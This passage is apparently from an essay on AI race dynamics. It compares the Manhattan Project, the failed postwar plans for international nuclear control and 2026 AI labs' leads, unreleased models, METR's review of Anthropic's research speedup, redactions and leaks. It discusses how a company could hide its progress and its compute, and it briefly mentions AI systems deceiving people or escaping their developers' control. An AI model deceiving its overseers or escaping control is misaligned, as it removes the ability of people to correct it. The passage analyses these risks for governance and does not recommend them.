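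Ord compares the 1942 calculation with the one for Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. It contributed more energy than the form they were relying on, and the explosion was three times as large as they had predicted. They had spent longer on their calculation than the 1942 group had, and they knew more about the physics. Ord therefore doubts that anyone in 1942 could have put the chance of a major error below 1 per cent.

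Suppose there was a 1 per cent chance of a serious mistake in the calculation, and a 10 per cent chance that the atmosphere would ignite if there was one. The risk was then one in 1,000, however reassuring the calculation looked. A second team that caught nine mistakes out of ten would have reduced it to one in 10,000. Ord suggests such a team, working separately, and another to argue against going ahead. The project employed thousands of scientists and could have set up both teams without telling outsiders, so secrecy does not fully excuse the lack of checking.

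Secrecy would have been a much bigger problem if the answer had been less reassuring. A German bomb would have been just as dangerous, so the United States could not have removed the risk by stopping alone. It would have had to warn the Germans, reveal its own project and hope that they believed it. The Germans had a similar worry. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Heisenberg could not assure him that a chain reaction would stay under control. An AI project on the quiet path that discovered a danger in its methods would also have to choose between warning its rivals and staying hidden.

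### Who could object

The secrecy also limited debate inside the project. Roosevelt left nuclear policy to a small committee, and Bush told the scientists not to discuss it or suggest ideas. Bush did this partly for security, but his diaries show that he also wanted to silence two leading physicists, Compton and Ernest Lawrence. Ord thinks shutting the scientists out was a serious mistake, because they did much of the best thinking about nuclear policy. The government could have asked for their advice in secret without promising to follow it.

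The project began as a way to deter a German bomb, but its leaders came to assume that they would use the weapon whether or not the enemy had one. Fewer than a dozen people dealt with wartime policy, and they ignored a group of Chicago scientists who tried to raise the question near the end. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb without first giving Japan a chance to surrender on terms it fully understood. The petition went through James Byrnes, an adviser who opposed it, and never reached Truman. Groves then dismissed many of the people who had signed. Earlier, he had sent Rossi Lomanitz, one of Oppenheimer's students, to the war in the Pacific on fairly weak suspicions. Anyone with doubts about the project would have had good reason to keep quiet.

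Officials gave little thought to the postwar years until May 1945, when a small committee began to consider them. Wellerstein argues that haste and secrecy left the United States with the false beliefs that there was a single atomic secret to protect and that the American monopoly could last a long time.

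## The Manhattan Project as a test of coordination

The atomic bomb project began as a race against Germany. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilard had helped write, urging President Roosevelt to look into the military uses of uranium. The following spring Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who had fled the Nazis and were working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. They told the British government that no shelter would protect people from such a weapon, and that the best defence was to threaten to reply with one. Ord quotes Frisch's later explanation that some German scientists had very probably had the same idea.

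Germany gave up on a bomb in 1942, but the Allies carried on. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed putting atomic energy under international control and failed to agree. These events are evidence about whether people stop racing once they learn that nobody is racing them, and whether rivals who fear the same weapon can agree to control it.

### Germany's decision in 1942

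The German Army Ordnance Office took over uranium research in September 1939. In December 1941, with the invasion of the Soviet Union going badly, the army received orders to stop research that would not produce results in time for the war, and it handed the uranium project to a civilian agency. In June 1942 Heisenberg told Speer he had doubts about a bomb, and Germany then abandoned the idea, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. Small-scale reactor research continued. The whole wartime project cost about 10 million marks, compared with about 2 billion for the V-2 rocket.

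Historians disagree about how serious the German project was. Mark Walker considers the German and American efforts comparable until the summer of 1942. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, argue that Germany never started a bomb programme. Nobody there wrote anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, so officials had no sound basis for a decision. They also think a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means. The American uranium plants eventually used nearly 1 per cent of US electricity, equivalent to about 3 per cent of Germany's. A few plutonium bombs might have been ready in 1944, but only if a crash programme had begun by about mid-1940, when Germany had just beaten France and saw no need for one.

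On either account, Germany was not racing for a bomb after mid-1942. Yet American fears peaked at that time. On 22 June 1942 Compton wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence about the German project and assumed that its scientists had got as far as his own. The warning also helped his case for speeding up the American programme.

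German scientists used the same argument. Walker describes how Heisenberg won support for more research by saying the Americans were probably working on the problem. In a postwar interview published by Stadt Haigerloch, the town where his team built its last reactor, Heisenberg said they had avoided asking for much money in 1942 because they did not want orders to build bomb factories. This may be true, but Walker points out that Heisenberg and his colleagues reinterpreted their wartime conduct once they had to defend it in public.

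### What the Allies knew, and when

In *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015), Wellerstein argues that the Allies gradually became confident that Germany had no bomb, rather than discovering it at a single moment.

| Date | What the Allies believed |
|---|---|
| June 1942 | Compton fears German bombs within a year |
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concludes that the German project is going nowhere |
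| January 1944 | Groves agrees that a German bomb is unlikely but will not rule it out |
| June 1944 | Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, tells members of Congress about the race in the past tense |
| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, who led scientists following the Allied armies, finds that Germany has no bomb and will not have one soon |
| Spring 1945 | Allied troops seize the German laboratories and scientists, which settles the matter |

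The British had a spy in Germany, the chemist Paul Rosbaud, who worked for a scientific publisher. They could also follow Heisenberg's movements more easily than they would have expected if he were running a secret weapons project, and they saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. Groves replied that Germany had enough uranium and had shown an early interest, and that the Allies had to explain both facts before they could relax.

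Libraries held more evidence. Popp and colleagues count some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in German journals during the war, many by the people a bomb project would have needed. Peierls surveyed these journals for the British early in the war and found them reassuring. In March 1944 Oppenheimer wrote to a security officer about a German paper that seemed to have been written without knowledge of something essential to a bomb, though he warned that this could be a deception. The Americans probably never studied the journals systematically.

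Groves's caution is easier to judge with some invented figures. Suppose officials initially saw a 50 per cent chance that Germany had a full-scale programme, and British intelligence had a 20 per cent chance of missing one. After the British found nothing, the chance of a German programme would be about 17 per cent. If a separate study of the journals, with the same chance of missing it, also found nothing, that would fall to about 4 per cent.

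Continuing at 17 per cent was reasonable with Hitler as the opponent, and many people would have continued even at 4 per cent. But paying a few physicists to read journals would have cost very little compared with the nearly $2 billion the American project spent. Ord is surprised by how little the Allies spied on the German project, given that fear of it was their main reason for building a bomb.

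### Why the work continued

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was the only scientist who left because the race was over. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, but *Joseph Rotblat* reports that he stayed because he thought the Germans might still find a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its project, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

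Rotblat later asked colleagues why they had stayed. The most common reason was that they wanted to see whether the theory worked, and they thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the first test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were not troubled by the question and were content to leave it to others.

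Officials at Los Alamos made it harder for scientists to act together. They produced a file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. They admitted the file was worthless after he refuted it, but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He agreed to say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. Colleagues who shared his doubts therefore could not know he had acted on them.

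The project's leaders had reasons of their own to continue. By 1944 so much money and effort had gone into the bomb that stopping was hardly conceivable, and the war with Japan was not over. Byrnes told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for its $2 billion. Ord calls this a terrible reason for using the bomb, since the money had already been spent.

Continuing the project in 1944 was defensible as insurance against Germany, but the lack of any plan for what to do if that insurance proved unnecessary is harder to defend. Nobody had decided in advance what evidence would be enough to stop the work, or even to reconsider its purpose, so its leaders could find a new reason to continue when the original one disappeared.

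### Belfield's mistaken races

In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield (2022) treats this history as a warning to people who work on AI. Gifted, well-meaning scientists believed they were in a close race with a totalitarian enemy, and mainly hastened the arrival of a dangerous weapon. He thinks they may have brought it forward by as much as a decade, because the United States would have struggled to justify the spending in peacetime. This is plausible but impossible to check, and Britain had independently concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

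His second case is the missile gap of 1957 to 1962. In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the Gaither Report warned the American government that it was falling behind in long-range missiles. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred by 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, worked 70-hour weeks on how to deter a surprise attack. He doubted that he would live to collect a pension, so he did not join the pension scheme. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate showed that the gap did not exist.

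Belfield argues that secrecy helped the mistake persist in both cases. Army and Navy officials had doubted the missile gap, but the government sidelined them. It then classified the corrected estimate above top secret, and the build-up continued despite the correction.

Several readers objected to Belfield's argument in the comments. One thought it relied on hindsight, because a Nazi bomb was a real possibility at the time and would have been catastrophic. Belfield largely agrees, and his essay calls the atomic scientists "arguably right, ex ante", or given what they knew then. Ord also considers the race against Germany reasonable. Belfield's criticism therefore applies mainly to what people did after they had better information.

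Another reader pointed out that two chosen cases cannot show that people usually overestimate their rivals. Belfield accepts this too and calls the essay a cautionary tale. American analysts underestimated Soviet progress and were surprised by the Soviet bomb in 1949. Together, the cases suggest that governments often know very little about their rivals and can either overestimate or underestimate them.

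Belfield mentions another mistaken race that is more worrying for the cooperative path. The United States announced in 1969 that it was ending its biological weapons programme, and in 1972 both superpowers signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union assumed that the Americans would cheat, and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States had in fact stopped, but the treaty included no way for the Soviet Union to check.

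### An agreement between allies

Even the United States and Britain, close allies, found it hard to cooperate on the bomb. British scientists were ahead in theory in 1941 and shared their findings. The Americans then overtook them, saw less to gain from the exchange and restricted it. Roosevelt and Churchill settled the quarrel in August 1943 with the Quebec Agreement. The agreement barred each country from using the bomb against the other, and required both to consent before either used it against anyone else or passed information to third parties. Britain also let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would get after the war.

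The agreement worked well in wartime. British scientists joined the American laboratories, though one of them, Klaus Fuchs, was a spy. The two governments bought up uranium together, and by the end of the war they controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore. Ord notes that this control could not last, because low-grade ore is plentiful. The Soviet Union learned of the purchases from a spy and could see that its allies were working against it.

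In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue their cooperation after the war. But they kept this agreement and the earlier one secret from Congress, which in August 1946 passed the McMahon Act and banned sharing atomic information even with Britain. A few months later Britain decided to build its own bomb. In 1948 it gave up its right to be consulted about American use of the bomb, and in 1952 it tested its own. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had shown that it could build a hydrogen bomb.

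The Quebec Agreement lasted as long as both sides needed it. Its secrecy made it easy to sign but left it without the support of the legislators who later had to honour it. Britain's experience also supports the worry that the smaller partners in MacAskill's joint AI project would have the least leverage just before the project succeeded.

### Bohr's proposal and the Franck Report

Bohr foresaw an arms race with the Soviet Union and wanted to prevent it by telling the Soviets about the bomb before anyone used it. He hoped they would then join in controlling it. Roosevelt seemed sympathetic in 1944, but Churchill rejected the idea outright. That September the two leaders agreed in writing not to tell the world about the bomb and to make sure Bohr was not leaking information to the Russians. In July 1945 Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive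 force.

Ord points out that Bohr's plan would have given away very little, because Soviet spies had already supplied the secrets. Stalin also knew that his allies were hiding the project from him, which probably increased his distrust. But Roosevelt and Churchill did not know how much had leaked, and being open with Stalin might not have changed his mind. It would at least have tested his intentions before either side had a weapon to give up.

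In June 1945 seven scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, made a related argument to the American government. The Franck Report predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. It argued that since a monopoly could not last, the country's safety would depend on an international agreement, and a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that such an agreement required. The scientists wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of other nations.

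A scientific panel that included Oppenheimer and Fermi considered a demonstration that month but could not think of one likely to make Japan surrender. The panel was mostly trying to end the current war, while the Franck Report was meant to prevent an arms race after it. The report's forecast of three or four years proved very accurate, much more so than later intelligence estimates.

### Two plans for international control

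After Hiroshima, even officials took radical ideas seriously. Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, oversaw a report on international control of atomic energy. It was published in March 1946 and drew heavily on Oppenheimer's ideas.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report concluded that inspection alone would fail. The same mines and plants can supply either power stations or bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended. The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority to control the world's uranium and thorium and run all the dangerous plants. Any dangerous plant run by a national government would then be a breach, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also do its own research, since inspectors who fell behind the science might not recognise a new threat.

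Its plants would be spread among several countries. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would have warning and would still have their own. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the report as relying more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it tougher. In his speech on 14 June 1946 he offered "a choice between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. He wanted punishment for violators to be certain, with no great-power veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a very different proposal.

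| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | By the authority, mainly to find secret mines and plants | By the authority, with free access to every country | No international inspection at first |
| Ownership | The authority controls uranium and runs dangerous plants | The authority owns or manages dangerous plants | Each country keeps its own |
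| Sanctions | None fixed in advance | Certain punishment, with no veto | Each country punishes violators under its own laws |
| Order of steps | Controls in stages, then the US gives up its bombs | Controls first, then the US gives up its bombs | A ban first, with all bombs destroyed within three months |

In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a version of Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered to allow periodic inspection of declared plants, though it still refused international ownership. The talks dragged on until the Soviet atomic test of 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957.

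### Why the talks failed

Some people blame Baruch for the plan's failure. The Soviet Union had few friends in the United Nations, so without a veto it could expect a hostile majority to judge it. But it also objected to foreign inspectors and international ownership, which were already in the milder report, so dropping the punishments would probably not have been enough to win its agreement.

The order of steps was a bigger obstacle, because each government proposed that the other take the larger risk first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory and halt its bomb project while the United States kept its bombs until some later stage. The Soviet plan required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether others were building them. Even simultaneous steps would have been unequal, because the Americans would still have known how to build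 a bomb, while the Soviet Union had never tested one.

Others doubt that the two governments wanted an agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks. Belfield attributes the failure both to American lack of interest and to Stalin's distrust. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that radical schemes can attract broad support when a technology threatens humanity's existence, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". For example, a government may back a plan that it expects its rival to reject.

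Stalin's early decision makes it likely that he would have refused any plan that left only the Americans with experience of the bomb. It does not prove that he wanted a bomb whatever the United States did, because in a trust dilemma he would also have built one if he expected the Americans to keep theirs. Neither American plan gave him much reason to expect otherwise. Nobody offered him an arrangement in which both sides gave up something comparable at each step, so we cannot tell whether he would have forgone the bomb if he had trusted the Americans to give up theirs.

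### Four years of monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, so no other country could threaten it with one. The monopoly may have reassured Western Europe. It also allowed the United States to propose a system of control from a position of strength, much as Aschenbrenner hopes the country could do with AI.

But it did not persuade the Soviet Union to accept the system. It also did not prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the Soviet blockade of West Berlin that June. It is hard to know whether Stalin would have gone further if the United States had not had the bomb.

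The monopoly had a weak effect partly because the United States had few bombs, only about a dozen in mid-1947. Wellerstein adds that the country came out of the war with no coherent policy on atomic energy and let its production system decline until the late 1940s. The monopoly also gave the United States little advantage in the race to build fusion weapons. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a weapon partly powered by fusion the following year.

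The American nuclear monopoly is a discouraging precedent for the monopolistic path. The American lead was much longer than the few months that most AI developers could hope for, yet the country neither secured lasting control nor used the time to make the technology safer for everyone. A monopoly on superintelligence might be far more powerful than one on a dozen bombs, but then rivals would also have more reason to prevent it.

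### How far AI resembles the bomb

The Manhattan Project worked for one customer, which could have ended it with an order. AI companies sell their products to the public, so slowing down costs them money and may drive away investors. But profits are easier to share than a military advantage, and governments can regulate companies in ways they cannot regulate each other. Ord adds that the world is not in a total war and that AI is not simply a weapon, so he hopes for a less intense arms race.

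AI developers also work much more publicly than the Manhattan Project did. The first public proof that an atomic bomb was possible came at Hiroshima, whereas anyone can try a new AI model on the day of its release. A government today is therefore unlikely to believe that a rival has a leading AI industry when it doesn't, but it could still misjudge what the rival is doing with unreleased models. Belfield suggests watching computing power, government spending and whether top researchers stop publishing.

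The biggest physical difference is that people can copy AI models. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki used about 6.3 kilograms of plutonium, which took the three American reactors about 11 days to produce. A spy who stole the design still had to find uranium and build reactors, but a thief who steals an AI model's weights has the finished product and can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Four years is therefore too high an estimate of how long a leader in AI could stay ahead after a theft.

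Computing power is the closest equivalent to uranium, because developers need large numbers of advanced chips and few companies can make them. But the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has a physical lower limit. The Anglo-American attempt to corner uranium also shows that control of a raw material can weaken quickly.

Large computing sites are easy to find, but it is hard to tell from outside what they are used for. Acheson and Lilienthal faced much the same problem with nuclear plants. They proposed international ownership, which was conceivable in 1946 because there was no nuclear power industry to take over. International ownership of computing sites today would mean taking over facilities that many businesses rely on, so close inspection of the largest training runs is a more realistic aim.

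Once physicists had ruled out igniting the atmosphere, an atomic bomb was mainly a danger to the people its owner might attack. The developer of a superintelligent system could also lose control of it, and that risk would give rivals a reason for restraint that Truman and Stalin never had. But it is difficult to convince them that the risk is real. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out that the world had seen atomic bombs destroy cities before governments debated how to control them, and that future technologies may give no such warning.

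These differences least affect the lessons about information and timing. Before joining a race, a government or company should find out whether its rival is racing and decide what evidence would make it slow down. Rivals should start talking before one of them has a decisive weapon to give up, and they should exchange concessions in steps small enough that neither is badly exposed if the other cheats.

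Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) also concludes that limited, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful authority. Governments would probably accept it more readily. But the weaker nuclear agency was founded when three countries already had bombs, and its job was to stop the weapon from spreading further. Such partial measures would be much less useful against AI if the first system to escape control could cause the disaster.

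## Leads, leaks and undisclosed models in today's industry

An AI company on the quiet path today would need a lead longer than the safety work takes and a way to hide its progress from rivals. With no wartime government to pay for it, the company would also need enough money to keep going without releasing its best models. Its leaders would need a reason to spend the time on safety instead of getting further ahead.

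Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught developers little about alignment. A year or two is one executive's guess, and he was arguing for a coordinated slowdown rather than a secret one, but the figure is useful to compare with the leads that companies have.

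### How long the leads are

No American company is clearly ahead of the others. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagship models in November 2026. On the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 per cent. But Astra scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. If the ranking depends on the test setup, neither company can count on a lead of months.

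Researchers mostly use open-weight models, which anyone can download, to compare American and Chinese developers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts, for each open-weight model, the days since a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A Claude model had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

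Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one capability index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones.

| What is compared | Source | Lag behind the best closed models |
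|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model (Chinese), 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| Best US open-weight model, same day | Raschka | 177 days |
| Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of task that models can complete | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Scores on nine public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Scores on eight private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |

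Some of the variation comes from timing. The lag Raschka measures grows by a day every day until the next open release, and it had reached 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The Next Web reported that Moonshot had already launched the model on 23 October, so the gap between the two companies was closer to seven weeks. Epoch AI's average evens out these swings.

The choice of test matters more. A developer can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, which may be why open models look about four months further behind on private tests. Comparisons across years are even less reliable. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, meaning that it matched a closed score from the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that scores models against the best of their era, finds that open models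 did not match GPT-4o until December 2024, seven months after its release.

Open-weight models are also an imperfect guide to China's AI capabilities, because Chinese companies keep some of their models closed. Bloomberg reported that in November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights and claimed that the model rivalled the best American ones.

These lags are all shorter than a year, and Mozilla's figures suggest that the gap is shrinking. The length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Mozilla also notes that the gap reopens with each round of closed releases.

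All of these figures describe public models. A company on the quiet path would care about the gap between its best internal model and its rivals' best internal models, which outsiders cannot measure.

### What companies have not released

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Retraction Watch reported that they contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. OpenAI chose when to reveal what the model could do, and although outsiders could check the proofs, they could not use the model or tell how long OpenAI had had it.

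Counting internal models can also change how fast progress appears. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see steady improvement with one sudden jump, but that the acceleration is plain once internal models are included. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says companies can run their models with perhaps 10,000 times as much computing power as the public can. A company therefore gets more than its customers do from the same model.

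The best outside evidence about a company's internal progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

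METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

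When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

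Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including forecasts, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Readers can therefore examine the argument from benchmarks but not the evidence that most persuaded METR. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be so, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

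An earlier report shows how much redaction can change readers' impressions. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public statement was accurate, but readers would probably have pictured a number well below 1.97.

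The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, judged from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

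In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review 113 days later, on 5 November, a longer delay than the 93-day lag Raschka found for the best open-weight model.

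### What faster research does to a lead

If only the leader speeds up, its lead grows quickly. Suppose a company is three months ahead, improves at twice the old pace for a year, and then pauses to work on safety. The table shows how long a rival would take to catch up.

| Rival's pace, compared with the old pace | Lead after a year, in months of progress at the old pace | Time for the rival to close it |
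|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 months |
| 1.4 | 10.2 | 7.3 months |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 months |

If only one company automated its research, it could therefore gain the one-year lead that Amodei has in mind. If its rivals did the same, the lead would shrink to six weeks. Amodei says that AI is starting to build the next generation of AI across the industry, so the last row is probably closer to the truth than the first. Even in the first row, the company would have to race for a year before it had time to be careful, and its models might become dangerous during that year.

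### The case for withholding, and who could still look

Anthropic says the redactions remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report in November 2026, and the company refused. White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, accepted in her reply, titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. She called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

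The argument is serious. If Anthropic has found ways to double the speed of AI research, publishing them would help every rival do the same and make the race more dangerous. But a company that only wanted to protect its profits would give the same reason, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart without seeing what the company removed.

The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but said Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. He also thought that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

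Byrne is right that confidential disclosure differs from publication, but every extra reader could still leak the information. A specialist government body would be safer than a committee of politicians for holding methods that speed up AI research. Yet Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

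Outside evaluators such as METR are a compromise, since they can see the evidence and report a conclusion. But Anthropic could redact whatever it chose, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague check that person's work.

The redactions hid how Anthropic was speeding up its research, but the report still revealed the speedup to every rival. A company on the quiet path would have to hide both the methods and the speedup. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress also makes a mutual slowdown harder to sustain, so a company that hid everything would weaken the cooperative path it might need if its own plan failed.

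### How secrets get out

Employees take secrets with them when they change jobs. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers while he was involved with Chinese technology companies. Most job changes are legal, but an engineer who joins a competitor still remembers which experiments failed at the old company.

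Similar worries can arise when one person holds two posts. In 2026 Matt Clifford took a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a British agency that funds research. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs another parliamentary committee, asked the government what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two organisations. She did not allege that any had passed.

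Rivals can also learn from a model's answers. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's outputs. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model this way. Researchers have also recovered parts of one of OpenAI's models by sending it ordinary queries. Sella Nevo said that nobody has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers cannot extract its secrets. A company that never releases its model avoids this problem but gives up the revenue.

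Publication also leaks information, but more slowly. Rivals can copy a new method from a paper, and even from a result published without its method they can learn that something works. OpenAI's manuscripts did not explain how it had built the model, but they showed every other developer that such a model was possible. A quiet project would want to keep that secret.

Someone might also break into a developer's systems. In October 2026 eSecurity Planet reported that researchers at a security startup had used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software, reaching salary records and internal messages in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the startup had overstated the risk, and that the intruders did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

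The weights were safe, but a rival could still learn from staff messages whether Anthropic was far ahead. A quiet project therefore has to protect its ordinary office systems almost as well as its models, even though many more employees use the office systems.

A project would need defences that AI Frontiers describes to protect the weights themselves from a foreign intelligence service, such as computers with no outside connection and checks on the origin of every component. After Edward Snowden leaked its secrets, America's National Security Agency began to require two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks. These measures would slow research, so a company that adopted them would lose some of the lead it was trying to protect.

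### Hiding the computers

A large AI project needs a great deal of electricity. An Nvidia H100 chip draws about 700 watts, or roughly 1,400 including the rest of the server and the cooling. A site with 100,000 of them would need about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. It would also need a grid connection or its own power station, and cooling equipment visible from the air. Researchers already use satellite images and building permits to follow the construction of such sites.

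A government could hide some of this by splitting the same chips among 20 sites that each used 7 megawatts and looked like ordinary data centres. But it would still have to obtain the chips and connect the sites well enough to train one model, and the builders, suppliers and power companies would all know something about the project.

A private company can hide its work much more easily, because it can use the same chips to answer customers' questions and train a secret model on the same day. Spies might learn something about the model's design from a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions, as AI Frontiers notes, but they would have to get close to the building.

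The best evidence would therefore come from the company's own records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate their computing power, how much of their research is done by AI, and how well they oversee their AI agents. It also gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. But before METR had reached any conclusion in its assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

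That check would have provided direct evidence of whether a leading company uses its advantage to work on safety. Without it, outsiders have to rely on the company's own account. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to studying, addressing and informing the public about AI risks. This is probably true, but that fraction could still be much smaller than the share devoted to capabilities.

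### Two organisations that chose to be quiet

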